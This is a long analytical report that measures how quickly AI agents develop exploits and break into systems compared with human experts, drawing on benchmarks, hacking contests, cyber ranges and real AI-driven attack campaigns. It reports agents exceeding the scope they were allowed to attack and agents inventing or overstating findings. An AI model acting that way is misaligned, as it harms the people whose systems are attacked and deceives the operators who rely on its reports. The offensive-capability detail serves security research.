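It is hard to say why this took so much longer than the hour in the Anthropic study. The agent was a different model, and it had to find the right fix, get past the browser's other protections and deliver the attack through a web page. For the most recent releases, it also needed a second flaw that Mozilla did not yet know about. According to KIberblick, the agent found this flaw again by itself in every attempt, so part of the measured time went into finding a zero-day rather than working from a patch. Mozilla fixed the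 second flaw on 27 October, which should make the same kind of attack harder on later versions.

Ament and colleagues also tried Google Chrome and spent around $100,000 on computing without a comparable success. They do not treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since a better model or better instructions might have succeeded. The 12-hour result therefore applies to Firefox, not to browsers in general. The Firefox research cost more than $100,000 in total, including early tests and a realistic offline copy of the environment, which kept the agent from seeing later information. A real attacker would need some of this preparation but could skip the offline copy.

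### Compiled updates with the preparation included

*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on compiled programs, gives the most detailed times from autumn 2026. Each of its 100 tasks uses a real flaw from one of 53 open-source projects. The agent receives the compiled program from before and after the fix, without source code, function names or a description of the flaw. It has to trigger the flaw and also break into a separate server that runs the old version, where obtaining a secret flag proves success.

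Three agents each attempted all 100 tasks once, with safeguards disabled and a nominal limit of 1,000 model calls per task. The mean times below include failed attempts, unlike the times for the fastest of three trials. The last column shows the total running time divided by the number of exploits.

| Agent | Mean hours per task | Flaws triggered | Exploits | Agent hours per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
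| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 2.13 | 88 | 20 | 10.7 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 1.26 | 85 | 6 | 21 |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 5.80 | 64 | 0 | no exploits |

Claude's runs were about 40% shorter than Codex's, but Claude needed twice as many hours per exploit. Both agents triggered most of the flaws, but Claude more often failed to turn a crash into control of the program. On the 22 tasks that at least one agent exploited, Claude stopped at a crash 13 times and Codex twice.

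The 10.7 hours is an average over many programs, and an attacker targeting one particular program may never succeed. Wijayadi and colleagues gave Codex three attempts at each of 20 exploitation tasks. It solved an average of 11.7% of them with one attempt, 20% with two and 25% with three.

In this test, the agents translated and compared the programs themselves, so the measured time includes this step, which the Windows test left out. In one 30-minute Codex run, a single command for this step took about eight minutes. In other runs, nearly all the time went to waiting for the model's responses. Claude's run on one task lasted 2.11 hours (about 127 minutes), of which roughly 116 minutes were spent waiting.

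CyberBinGym also tests whether the patch helps the attack, since an agent might find flaws in the old program without it. On 20 tasks, Codex triggered the flaw 55% of the time with only the old program and 90% with both versions. Its exploit rate rose from 10% to 25%, a difference of three tasks. The patch seems to have shown the agent where to look. It also gave the agent a way to check a crash, because an input that crashed only the old version had probably hit the right flaw.

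But some of the exploits did not use the flaw that the patch fixed. The researchers reviewed the 26 successful runs and found that the patch had pointed directly to the exploited flaw in 17. In seven others, it had influenced the search without revealing that flaw, and in four of those Codex judged the patched flaw too weak and looked for a better one. The link was unclear in the last two. In the Windows test, an exploit of a different flaw would have counted as a failure, even though a real attacker could use any flaw that worked.

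The programs in the main test lacked several protections that software makers commonly turn on. With them on, Codex exploited only two of the 20 programs it had exploited before. The researchers warn that luck and problems in delivering the attack to the server account for part of the drop. Even so, the 10.7 hours per exploit probably understates the time an attacker would need against well-protected software.

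### Flaws that need less work

The flaws in these experiments are mostly errors in how a program handles memory, and an attacker who can crash a program through such an error may still be far from controlling it. With other kinds of flaw, triggering the flaw can be nearly the same as taking control. If a program passes a stranger's text to the operating system as a command, an attacker who triggers the flaw is already running commands. *PoCEvolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied this and four other kinds of flaw in JavaScript packages. Its system worked from the fix alone and produced a working proof of concept for up to 85.3% of 190 flaws, depending on the model and setup. The average cost was under 25 cents per flaw in every setup. The times for browsers and kernels are therefore a poor guide to simpler software, where an exploit in 10 to 15 minutes is much easier to believe.

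Cost figures also depend on what counts as an exploit. Anyday Security (2026), in *"No Public PoC" Is Dead*, reports that GLM-5.3 "exploited" more than 200 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and Linux from the advisory and patch alone, at a median cost of $25.42. To count as a success, an attempt had to produce at least a crash that the researchers could reproduce. The company offers the resulting proofs of concept to defenders, so it has a commercial interest in the result. It reports no times, and cost is a weak substitute for them because an attacker who runs ten agents for an hour pays about the same as one who runs a single agent for ten hours.

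### What laboratory timings leave out

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection "all take time and resources too". The experiments leave out these steps almost entirely. To use the Windows exploits, an attacker would first need an ordinary account on the victim's machine. A Firefox attack requires the victim to visit the attacker's page while still running a version the exploit works on. The exploit also has to work in conditions the attacker didn't choose. The Windows exploits had to succeed a second time on a fresh machine, which ruled out dependence on anything the agent had left behind. But a company's computers may have different settings and security software that blocks the attack.

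The experiments also leave out the time an attacker needs to notice a patch, but an attacker who watches public source code can start well before the official notice. Tran and colleagues examined 26,803 flaws with public fixes and found that 97.1% had a fix in public code before the CVE entry appeared, with a median gap of 18 days. If such an attacker built an exploit in an hour and used it the same day, the time-to-exploit counted from the CVE entry would be negative, even though the exploit came from a patch. Some attackers may not need the patch. In Schneier (2026), *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, a developer describes agents that found a flaw from a rough idea of what it was.

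Xiao and colleagues give no times for people working on the same 39 patches, so their study can't be used to calculate the ratio between the agent's speed and a specialist's. As evidence that exploits used to take weeks, they mention the WannaCry attack of 2017, which came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. But WannaCry used an exploit that the US National Security Agency had written before the patch existed, and that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked about a month after it, so the 59 days don't show how long a person needs to build an exploit from a patch. Their other examples are the public exploit for a 2023 flaw called Citrix Bleed, which took about two weeks, and a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. Both periods can include days when nobody was working on the flaw.

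## Timed comparisons between agents and human operators

Only about 12% of the studies covered by the survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) compare an AI agent with humans. Most of the timings come from hacking contests, where people and agents are timed on the same challenges. Agents have often matched or beaten strong human teams for the first few hours, then slowed sharply once they had solved the challenges within their reach. In tests on whole networks, agents have matched good professionals over a working day, but these comparisons mostly count findings and don't measure how long each side took to gain a stated level of control.

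### Ten minutes against twelve hours

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026 and reported that it solved one task in 10 minutes and 22 seconds. The same task takes an expert about 12 hours, roughly 70 times as long.

That ratio describes one success on one task and leaves out failed attempts. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI tests models on 95 capture-the-flag tasks, and GPT-5.5's average success rate on the hardest of the four levels was 71.4%. The task was probably also a favourable example, since the ratio tends to be largest where the human time is longest, and the longest task behind AISI's time horizons is 12 hours. An agent that takes ten minutes over a one-hour task is only six times as fast as a person.

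The human time is uncertain too. AISI has only a few measured times for its six tasks of eight hours or more, and it notes that other experts might be faster or slower than the ones it timed. But even an expert who finished in three hours would have taken 17 times as long as the model, so an error in the human time can't explain the gap. The ratio may not hold for other tasks, because AISI finds that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and can easily complete others that people find hard. METR's statement that agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete is a safer guide to the usual case, although METR's tasks are mostly software engineering.

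### Fast starts in the 2025 contests

In March 2025, the research group Palisade Research and the contest company Hack The Box ran a 48-hour contest of 20 challenges for people and autonomous agents. Petrov and Volkov (2025) report in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* that four of the seven agents solved 19 challenges. The best agent came 20th because ties went to the faster team. Most agents were ahead of most people but had no clear advantage over specialists. The median of the three best agents and the median of the ten best human teams rise almost together in a chart reproduced in The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*. Some human players attributed their speed to years of competing and familiarity with the standard techniques.

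The organisers had made this contest easy for agents to enter. All the challenges were in cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), and contestants could solve them on their own computers. Palisade had also set the difficulty so that its own earlier agent would solve about half. A week later, agents entered a larger contest in which about two-thirds of the 62 challenges required interacting with other machines. The best agent solved 20 and came 859th among more than 8,000 teams.

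Anthropic entered its model Claude in several contests that year, including Palisade's first. The researcher running Claude started it 32 minutes late, and it finished 30th of 161 teams. Anthropic calculates that it would have come 22nd if it had started on time. Measured from its own start, it kept pace with the fastest human team for about 17 minutes. Several copies of Claude worked on different challenges at once, much as members of a human team do.

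In June 2025, Claude competed in an invitation-only contest that Airbnb ran for about 180 teams from technology companies. It solved 13 of the 30 challenges in the first hour, which put it in fourth place, but it solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th. At two harder contests in April 2025, it solved no challenges, although about 70% of the teams at one of them also solved none.

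### Forty-eight hours with an industrial contest

A 48-hour contest run by the industrial security company Dragos in October 2025 gives a fuller record of how an agent's pace changes. It had 34 challenges and more than 1,000 teams. In *Cybersecurity AI in OT*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) describe how their company's agent, CAI, performed. CAI had been the best agent in both Palisade contests. The table compares it with the five human teams that finished above it. Scores exclude penalties for using hints.

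| Team | Hours to 5,000 points | Hours to 10,000 | Hours to 15,000 | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gr1dGuardi4ns | 1.68 | 7.47 | 9.28 | 1st |
| hxteam | 4.43 | 20.37 | 29.52 | 2nd |
| OTóż.to | 1.65 | 7.13 | 24.64 | 3rd |
| Adamastor | 2.26 | 5.59 | 23.53 | 4th |
| TugaPwners | 2.11 | 5.84 | 24.27 | 5th |
| CAI | 3.45 | 5.42 | 8.57 | 6th |

CAI trailed four of the five teams at 5,000 points, but it reached 10,000 points about ten minutes before anyone else and led the contest at hours seven and eight. It solved 23 challenges in the first seven hours and nine more over the next 13 hours. Its operators stopped it at hour 24.

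The slow start was partly due to the human operators, who had to fetch each challenge and submit each flag. On one challenge, CAI output the flag after 26 seconds but kept checking for several minutes, and the official solving time was 6 minutes and 38 seconds.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues calculate that CAI scored its first 10,000 points 37% faster than the average of the top five teams. That average includes hxteam, which took over 20 hours to reach 10,000. Without hxteam, the advantage falls to 18%, and CAI was only 3% faster than the fastest human team.

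It is hard to tell how much of CAI's later slowdown reflects the agent's own limits. By hour 20 it had only two challenges left, one that nobody solved and one that only the top three teams solved. Its operators also say they paused it on purpose. Human teams slowed down too. The top five averaged 20 solutions in the first seven hours and fewer than 13 in the remaining 41. CAI reached its final score within about 20 hours, while the two human teams with the same score before penalties reached it on the second day. Its sixth place therefore understates its speed. However, nearly half of its points came from forensics and the analysis of recorded network traffic, which are closer to a defender's work than to breaking in.

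### People working with agents

In November 2025, Hack The Box ran a much larger comparison, a 72-hour contest called NeuroGrid with 36 challenges. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 teams that didn't. Among the top 5% of teams on each side, those with agents solved challenges about four times as fast. They were nearly three times as fast in the top 10%, but only 1.4 times as fast across all teams. A human team was the only one to finish all 36 challenges. The best AI-augmented team solved 32, and three challenges were not solved by any team that used AI.

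People directed the agents throughout, so these results apply to skilled hackers using agents, not to agents alone. The fourfold figure also comes from only six teams (5% of 120).

The speeds are also medians among only the teams that solved each challenge, which tends to make the side that solves less look faster than it is. The AI-augmented teams solved more in NeuroGrid, so their advantage was probably larger than it looked.

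SecurityBrief US reports that the weaker AI-augmented teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. Hack The Box sells training in using AI for security, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that agents help skilled people most.

In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran 12 combinations of agent and model, without human help, on 17 new challenges during a 24-hour university contest. The best combination would have come second, with about a fifth of the cumulative runtime. That total is closer to working time than to elapsed time, so it doesn't show how much sooner the agent would have finished. Agents sometimes got stuck repeating the same commands, or kept guessing by brute force after the evidence suggested that this wouldn't work, and a person could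 often have redirected them. The human competition was also fairly weak. Of the 41 contestants in the study, 34 were undergraduates and 17 had never entered such a contest.

### The same challenges a year later

Two studies by the research organisation RAND allow a comparison between people in 2025 and agents in 2026. In the first, novices and more technical users, some with a background in security, had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025, but almost never solved the harder challenges. In the second, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. Its instructions were simple and contained no real security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when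 a process hung.

These results can't be turned into a speed ratio. On the harder challenges, the agent took less than an hour, while most people would have needed more than eight hours, if they had ever finished. The participants weren't professional hackers, so a specialist might have been much faster. In at least one case, a model also saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the target, which a first attacker couldn't do.

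### Ten hours on a university network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, compared ten professional testers with several agents on a large university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. All of them used the same type of attack machine. The researchers asked the human testers to work for at least ten hours over up to four days. They ran their own agent, ARTEMIS, for 16 hours but counted only the first ten.

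Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and severity, but not for speed. The researchers tested two versions of ARTEMIS. The version that used models from several companies scored 95.2 and placed second overall, behind one person who scored 111.4. The version that used only GPT-5 scored 53.2 and beat five of the ten people.

ARTEMIS usually left longer gaps between its submissions than the people did. The better version made nine valid findings in ten hours, or about one every 67 minutes, while the two most productive people made 13 each. It came second partly because its findings were serious, and only one person had a higher severity score. It also worked for longer. *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* (Jones, 2025) reports that only ARTEMIS was still submitting findings after eight and a half hours, and that only one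 person submitted any after eight hours.

The gaps are a poor measure of how long each break-in took. ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at once, so it could work on several findings during one gap. A separate part of the system then tried to reproduce each finding before it was submitted. The human testers also had to document their findings, so a tester might take over a server in five minutes and then spend half an hour writing the report.

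The other agents mostly stopped early. OpenAI's Codex ended its run after 17 minutes, and an agent called CyAgent finished in under two hours with each of the two models it used. Claude Code and another agent refused the task, and one more got stuck in the early scanning stage. Codex made four valid findings, about one every four minutes, which was far faster than anyone managed over the full window, so a 17-minute contest might have ranked the participants very differently. But agents of this kind mostly reported problems that an automatic scanner could pick up, and Codex's final score beat only two people.

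### Why active time did not predict success

Lin and colleagues also measured how long each person was active, counting someone as active if they had typed within a three-minute window. They found no correlation between active time and success.

Typing is a weak measure of a tester's work. Screen recordings showed some testers starting a scan and coming back later for the results, while others explored by hand as their scans ran. The measure can miss ten minutes spent reading scan results, even though the tester may spot the weakness during that time. It also leaves out earlier preparation. The top scorer had examined the public part of the network before receiving the attack machine.

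Where testers looked and whether they followed up seems to have mattered more. Most findings were each made by only one or two people, so much depended on which part of the network a tester explored. The best testers carefully checked the results of their automated tools, while weaker ones trusted the tools too much. One strong tester noticed an exposed directory server that others reported as a flaw, but never returned to it. ARTEMIS started a sub-agent as soon as it noticed something similar.

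More time might not have helped ARTEMIS either. Eight of the ten people found a way to control a Windows machine through a web interface, which ARTEMIS missed because it struggled with graphical pages. It reported some minor problems with the same system and moved on. Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version up to two hours for each attempt at four flaws it had missed, with different levels of hints. It found each flaw at least once, which suggests that it had trouble spotting the flaws rather than exploiting them.

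The comparison had no active defence. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, so neither side had to spend time avoiding detection. Professional tests usually last one to two weeks, and a longer window would have given the human testers more time to pursue difficult leads.

### Eight hours with and without AI

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more tightly controlled comparison in *Beyond Automation*. They paired 40 testers by experience and gave each person eight hours on an identical copy of a mock network. One member of each pair could use Claude Code running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while the other had no AI. They also ran the same agent alone with the same time limit. Attackers had to break through the network's outer zone to reach its internal machines.

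| Who was testing | Score | Findings | Reached the internal network |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 26.75 on average | 5.6 on average | 3 of 20 |
| People with AI | 65.95 on average | 15.3 on average | 13 of 20 |
| Agent alone | 76 | 22 | No |

The agent alone had more findings than the average for either group. Its time-to-compromise for an internal machine was more than eight hours, if it would have succeeded at all. This was a single run with one model, so a stronger agent could well have succeeded. People's scores also varied enormously, and the highest score overall, 158, went to someone working without AI.

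The AI-assisted testers intervened 1,131 times, most often to tell the agent what to do next. About a fifth of the interventions were meant to restrict or stop it. The agents often went beyond the machines the testers had permission to attack, and the agent working alone did so 73 times. Criminals have no such limits, so they could skip some of this supervision, though they might have other reasons to control an agent.

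### Cyber ranges and the missing clock

AISI's cyber ranges come closer to a full intrusion. In one range, The Last Ones, the agent starts without any passwords and must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 completed the range in two of ten attempts, and AISI later put the number at three. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten.

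These results show that agents can complete an attack that would take an expert 20 hours. They don't show how long the agents took, because AISI plots completed steps against tokens used. That is sensible for comparing models, since a busy server slows an agent down without changing its token count. But the token total is hard to convert into time because it combines text the model reads with text it writes, and writing takes much longer per token.

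The range tests used up to 100 million tokens. In the developer logs described earlier, Claude models had a median speed of 46.8 tokens per second. At that speed, a model would take about six hours to write 1% of the 100 million tokens and about 30 hours to write 5%. Neither figure includes the time for running tools, so it's unclear from the chart whether the agent was faster than the 20-hour expert.

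One completion time is now available for a harder cyber range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, covers a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for the attacker. Both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Antipov (2026) reports in a Russian news article, *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI*, that GPT-6.2 succeeded in all 12 attempts and that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

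The 5 hours and 18 minutes on Zero Energy was the fastest run, not a typical one. Comparing it with the 20 hours that AISI estimates for The Last Ones doesn't give a valid speed ratio, because The Last Ones is a different, easier network. A valid ratio would require a skilled person's time on Zero Energy.

### When failures cancel out the speed

Retries could cancel out an agent's speed advantage. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts on The Last Ones. At that rate it would need five attempts per success on average, or 20 hours if each attempt took four. AISI estimates that an expert would also need 20 hours.

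The objection is strongest where the agent never succeeds. In the test on compiled programs, Wijayadi and colleagues found that the agents with GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 spent longest on type-safety flaws, in which a program treats one kind of data as another. They averaged about 3.5 and 2.5 hours per task, respectively. Both could trigger several of these flaws, but neither turned any into an exploit. An attacker who kept retrying would have fallen further behind a person who could write the exploit.

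Claude spent more time on average on low-complexity tasks (1.47 hours) than on high-complexity ones (1.25 hours), so an attacker can't assume that a long run means a hard target.

On the task that GPT-5.5 solved in ten minutes, the model could fail 68 times before succeeding and still finish before the expert, if each failed run took as long as the successful one. Comparisons that include the agent's failures should also include those of human testers. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, 17 of the 20 testers without AI made no finding on the internal network in eight hours.

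The objection therefore matters most for attacks at the limit of a model's ability, and that limit is rising quickly. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so the test produced no time for it, while failed attempts added nothing to GPT-6.2's elapsed time.

### How good the human times are

AISI's 20-hour human time for The Last Ones is an estimate, as are the human times for most of AISI's shorter tasks. Contests provide measured times, but these often include time not spent working. Hack The Box, for example, starts the clock when a participant first opens a challenge and stops it when they submit the flag. Someone who opens a challenge in the evening and solves it the next morning could have a recorded time of 12 hours for one hour of work. The method then takes the median of these times, which excludes everyone who never finished.

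The humans' experience also matters, because a professional who has competed for years is a very different baseline from an undergraduate at a first contest. Petrov and Volkov tested this by changing which teams they counted as experts. The agents' 50% time horizon was about one hour based on the median participant and, according to The Decoder, 1.3 hours based on the top 1% of teams. The difference was surprisingly small, perhaps because strong teams open many challenges at once and leave some waiting.

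Participants also had different incentives to work quickly. In Palisade's first contest, faster teams won ties. The testers in the ARTEMIS study each received a flat $2,000, and the scoring favoured difficult exploits over easy ones. They had little reason to take control of a machine quickly, so they probably weren't working as fast as they could.

The same study shows how counting only working hours can hide an agent's speed advantage. It compared ten hours of human work with ten hours of continuous running by ARTEMIS, which is a fair way to compare productivity. But elapsed time matters more to a defender, and the people could spread their hours over four days. Someone who worked two and a half hours each day would finish more than three days after starting, while ARTEMIS would finish in ten hours.

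A baseline without AI is also becoming less realistic. In Yu and colleagues' survey of 167 people with penetration testing experience, 95% had used AI tools for it in the previous year. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in a 2026 Hack The Box contest used agents. The median solution came 13.8 hours after the start, down from 26 hours two years earlier. The challenges, contestants and tools all changed in that time, so the agents' effect can't be isolated from these data.

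## Timelines of real attacks carried out with AI agents

In the best-documented real attack with AI agents, the attacker went from an empty folder to control of a stranger's server in just under four hours. But that work began almost four days after the patch came out, and the mass attack did not start until the following morning. Contests and laboratory tests leave out such delays.

### The PaperCut attack

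PaperCut makes software that schools, universities and companies use to manage printers. On 27 August 2026, it warned customers that attackers were breaking into servers running its software, and the next day it identified the two flaws behind the break-ins. GreyNoise (2026), which records attacks through a worldwide network of sensors, published a timeline of how one attacker then used those flaws. The attacker, probably a Russian speaker, directed hundreds of agents running a DeepSeek model in the Codex scaffold.

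The table starts with PaperCut's first patch because the company gives a date but no hour for its first warning. According to PaperCut's *URGENT Security Advisory* (2026), the patch came out at 16:10 UTC, at least six hours after the warning. The fourth row mentions a domain administrator, who controls the accounts and machines across an organisation's Windows network.

| Event | Time (UTC) | Time since the previous event |
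|---|---|---|
| First patch | 27 August, 16:10 | |
| Attacker creates an empty workspace | 31 August, 14:44 | 94 h 35 min |
| First control of a real server | 31 August, 18:39 | 3 h 55 min |
| First domain administrator | 31 August, 21:00 | 2 h 20 min |
| Mass launch | 1 September, 08:30 | 11 h 30 min |

The mass launch came 112 hours after the patch. The wait before the work began took up 84% of that time, and the overnight gap took up another 10%. Developing the exploit and getting it to work on a real server took 3.5%. If the agents had done this ten times as fast, the launch could have come three and a half hours earlier. If the attacker had started when the patch came out and worked at the same pace, with the same overnight gap, the launch would have come at about 10:00 on 28 August, nearly four days earlier.

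GreyNoise doesn't explain the first wait, which ran from a Thursday to a Monday. The attacker may have taken the weekend off or been busy with other targets. GreyNoise had seen attacks on other companies' products from the same internet address since early July. The last event on 31 August came at midnight Moscow time and the next at ten in the morning, so the attacker seems to have slept during the overnight gap. That is only a guess, since a Russian speaker may live anywhere and a timeline of 25 events may omit work done overnight.

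The attacker probably lost few targets because of the delay. Less than 90 minutes into the work, a scan found 462 servers that looked vulnerable. Huntress' *PaperCut Actively Exploited* (2026) reports that 47% of the roughly 2,500 installations the security company tracks ran old versions with no patch available.

It is also unclear which patch to measure from, because PaperCut issued three emergency patches in five days. Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026) warns that owners who had installed only the first or second were not fully protected. The third, the most complete fix available at the time, came out at 08:22 UTC on 1 September, only about eight minutes before the mass launch.

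### Inside the four hours

The early steps overlapped. The attacker had a first list of targets after 34 minutes, before GreyNoise's entry for comparing the old and new versions of the software and developing exploits. At 16:04 the system prompted the attacker for permission to continue. The next event, a finished scanning tool, came less than five minutes later, so the approval caused little delay. If the prompt had appeared after the attacker went to bed, the delay could have lasted all night.

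GreyNoise doesn't say when the exploit first worked in a test. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, a separate investigation of the same campaign, puts the first successful local test before the scanning tool, which GreyNoise dates to 16:09. If both companies mean the same tool, the exploit development time was under 85 minutes. The attacker needed another two and a half hours to take over a real server, and spent part of that time setting up a practice network with invented users.

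Both figures are harder to interpret than the laboratory timings by Xiao and colleagues, because this attacker could use other people's work. The attacker's first steps included searching the internet for existing exploits. Rapid7 noted on the same day that there was a public module for testing servers for the two flaws, and Blackpoint Cyber found that the attacker later used this module where the original exploit was unreliable.

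The attacker also spent part of the next 2 hours and 20 minutes on other targets, removing those in 28 countries using a list from earlier campaigns and assembling a separate kit of tools for each remaining target. GreyNoise dates the kits to 20:50 and the first domain administrator compromise to 21:00.

### Eleven organisations in 26 seconds

When the mass attack began, the agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, an average of one every 2.4 seconds. Each break-in may have taken longer than that, because hundreds of sessions were running at once.

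By then the attacker had a working exploit, a list of targets and the kits. The 26 seconds cover only delivery, so they aren't comparable with the four hours of development. Fast delivery doesn't require AI, and Blackpoint describes the program that attacked up to 200 servers at once as ordinary automation. The AI seems to have helped mostly between runs, when someone had to work out why an attack had failed and change the code.

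The attack slowed after its opening seconds. Reaching 11 organisations in 26 seconds is a rate of about 1,500 an hour, but the count for the first hour was 78. It rose to a little over 223 servers by 23:12 that day and at least 440 by 15:45 the next day, an average of about 14 an hour over the 31 hours.

Full control of a network was much rarer. GreyNoise reports that the attacker became domain administrator at only 12 of the 395 organisations that GreyNoise could identify, or 3%. Where the attacker succeeded, it took between 5 and 144 minutes, including seven minutes at a high school in the United States. There is no median time-to-compromise for a whole network across all 395 organisations, because the attacker had not taken full control at 97% of them when GreyNoise last looked.

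The range also seems to exclude time when the attacker was idle, which makes it closer to working time than elapsed time. GreyNoise mentions delays of several days between first access and domain administrator access, which it attributes entirely to the attacker's failure to follow up. Those delays are consistent with a maximum of 144 minutes only if the idle days are excluded. Some victims therefore had days to find the intruder.

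The attack on the first victim was probably the slowest of the 12. It took about 140 minutes, based on rounded timestamps, including the time spent building the kits. Some of the fastest attacks may have been easy, since the print server at certain organisations already had administrator rights over the whole network, so the agent had almost nothing left to do.

### Failures and interruptions

Blackpoint found the campaign after stopping a break-in at a PaperCut server. It traced the attack to a server that the attacker had left open to anyone, where files recorded the project's history. The files confirm that the work began on 31 August and produced a scanning tool within hours. Both companies studied the same attacker's server, so their agreement on this timeline is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources.

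The files also record many failures. The first full run, on 1 September, had 517 targets. A summary from that day sorted 291 failed targets by what had gone wrong. In 161 cases, the attack ran to its final step but the expected result never appeared. The agents used such lists to plan narrower retries, and the attacker's program could run up to 100 rounds. On 3 September, a day after the last break-in on GreyNoise's timeline, 367 of the project's 398 candidate networks counted as failed or incomplete.

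The two companies describe the human role differently. GreyNoise told SC Media (*PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*, 2026) that the overwhelming majority of tasks were autonomous, with a handful of apparent human interruptions. Blackpoint writes that the campaign "is not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation". Both can be right, because people may have done very little of the work in this attack, but their few choices about when to start, when to resume and which victims to pursue probably account for most of the elapsed time.

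Human interruptions could also save time. The attacker stopped one long scan before it finished, and the project notes then listed ways to make the next one faster, such as a quick first check to skip servers that weren't running PaperCut.

### The attackers who came first

Other attackers had exploited the flaws before any patch existed. PaperCut's chief executive writes in *Behind the scenes* (Chris, 2026) that the first report came from an education customer at 23:42 UTC on 26 August, and that a second organisation reported similar activity about seven hours later. Huntress found evidence of break-ins at two of its customers, on 26 and 27 August. The time-to-exploit for these flaws, counted from disclosure, is therefore negative, and the AI campaign had no effect on it. The agents took over their first real server 115 hours after the education customer's report.

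Huntress says one of the early break-ins lasted less than two minutes. Huntress doesn't mention an AI agent, and the intruder did little beyond checking the type of machine, so a short logged duration alone is poor evidence of AI.

The defenders were also quick. PaperCut worked out much of the attack from its customers' logs and shipped its first patch 16 and a half hours after the first report. Huntress had rebuilt a complete exploit by the time it published its findings on 27 August. Neither company reports how many hours of work the reconstruction took, and both had traces of a real attack to guide them, so these cases don't show how long a human would need for the attacker's task. But specialists evidently had a working exploit days before the agents did.

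PaperCut had expected a second wave of attacks. Chris recalls that after an earlier flaw in 2023, groups that joined in once the details were public did much of the damage. The AI campaign fits this pattern, and its agents may have done more to increase the number of victims than to make the attacks start sooner.

### Minutes of analysis, no break-in

In another case, an agent worked fast but without success. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, examined a campaign by a Chinese-speaking attacker who gave orders to a DeepSeek-based agent through a messaging app. In a session on 7 May 2026, the agent first found 84 servers running one product, but the attack failed because of how the target was set up. The agent then compared ten product families on its own, chose a more promising one and found 25,209 systems in China that used it.

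The agent sampled about 100 addresses, checked roughly 40 and found three that ran vulnerable versions. One server had three web forms that the exploit might have used, but all of them required a login. The agent scanned more than 50 others without success, and the recovered session ends there.

Unit 42 writes that the agent did "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes". It gives no measured time for a person doing the same work, and the claim is hard to reconcile with Unit 42's own numbers. Even 200 hours would give a person two hours for each of the 100 sampled addresses, and the agent checked the software version on fewer than half of them. The agent also didn't look at all 25,209 systems one by one, which might take a person 200 hours at about half a minute each.

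The confirmed break-ins came from the attacker's manual work. The attacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 servers of another kind, using conventional scripts. One government target in Malaysia took several days of repeated attempts. The autonomous part of the campaign produced no confirmed break-in, so it has no time-to-compromise, however quick its analysis was. Unit 42 considers this a narrow failure, because servers with weaker settings would have been vulnerable to the same attacks. That is plausible, but the agent had tens of thousands of systems to choose from and stopped after trying a small sample.

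### The espionage campaign of 2025

The claim that agents attack at superhuman speed comes largely from an earlier case. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work.

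Two examples in the report set the agent's time beside the operator's.

| Stage | Agent's work | Operator's work |
|---|---|---|
| From first scan to a foothold and a survey of internal systems | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| From stolen passwords to a sorted copy of a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

In both examples, the operator accounted for between about 1% and 14% of the combined working time. That covers reviewing and approving, but not the time the agent spent waiting for the operator to look. Anthropic estimates that a campaign has perhaps four to six critical human decisions. If the agent waited an hour for each, the delays would add four to six hours, as much as a whole stage of its work, and a single decision that came up overnight could add more.

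Anthropic originally announced that the agents made thousands of requests per second, but corrected this the next day to thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second. Even the corrected figure is a poor measure of how quickly a target was compromised, because the agents worked on several organisations at once and a request may be a trivial step. The agents also slowed the operators down by overstating findings and sometimes inventing them. For example, they reported passwords that didn't work, so someone had to check the results.

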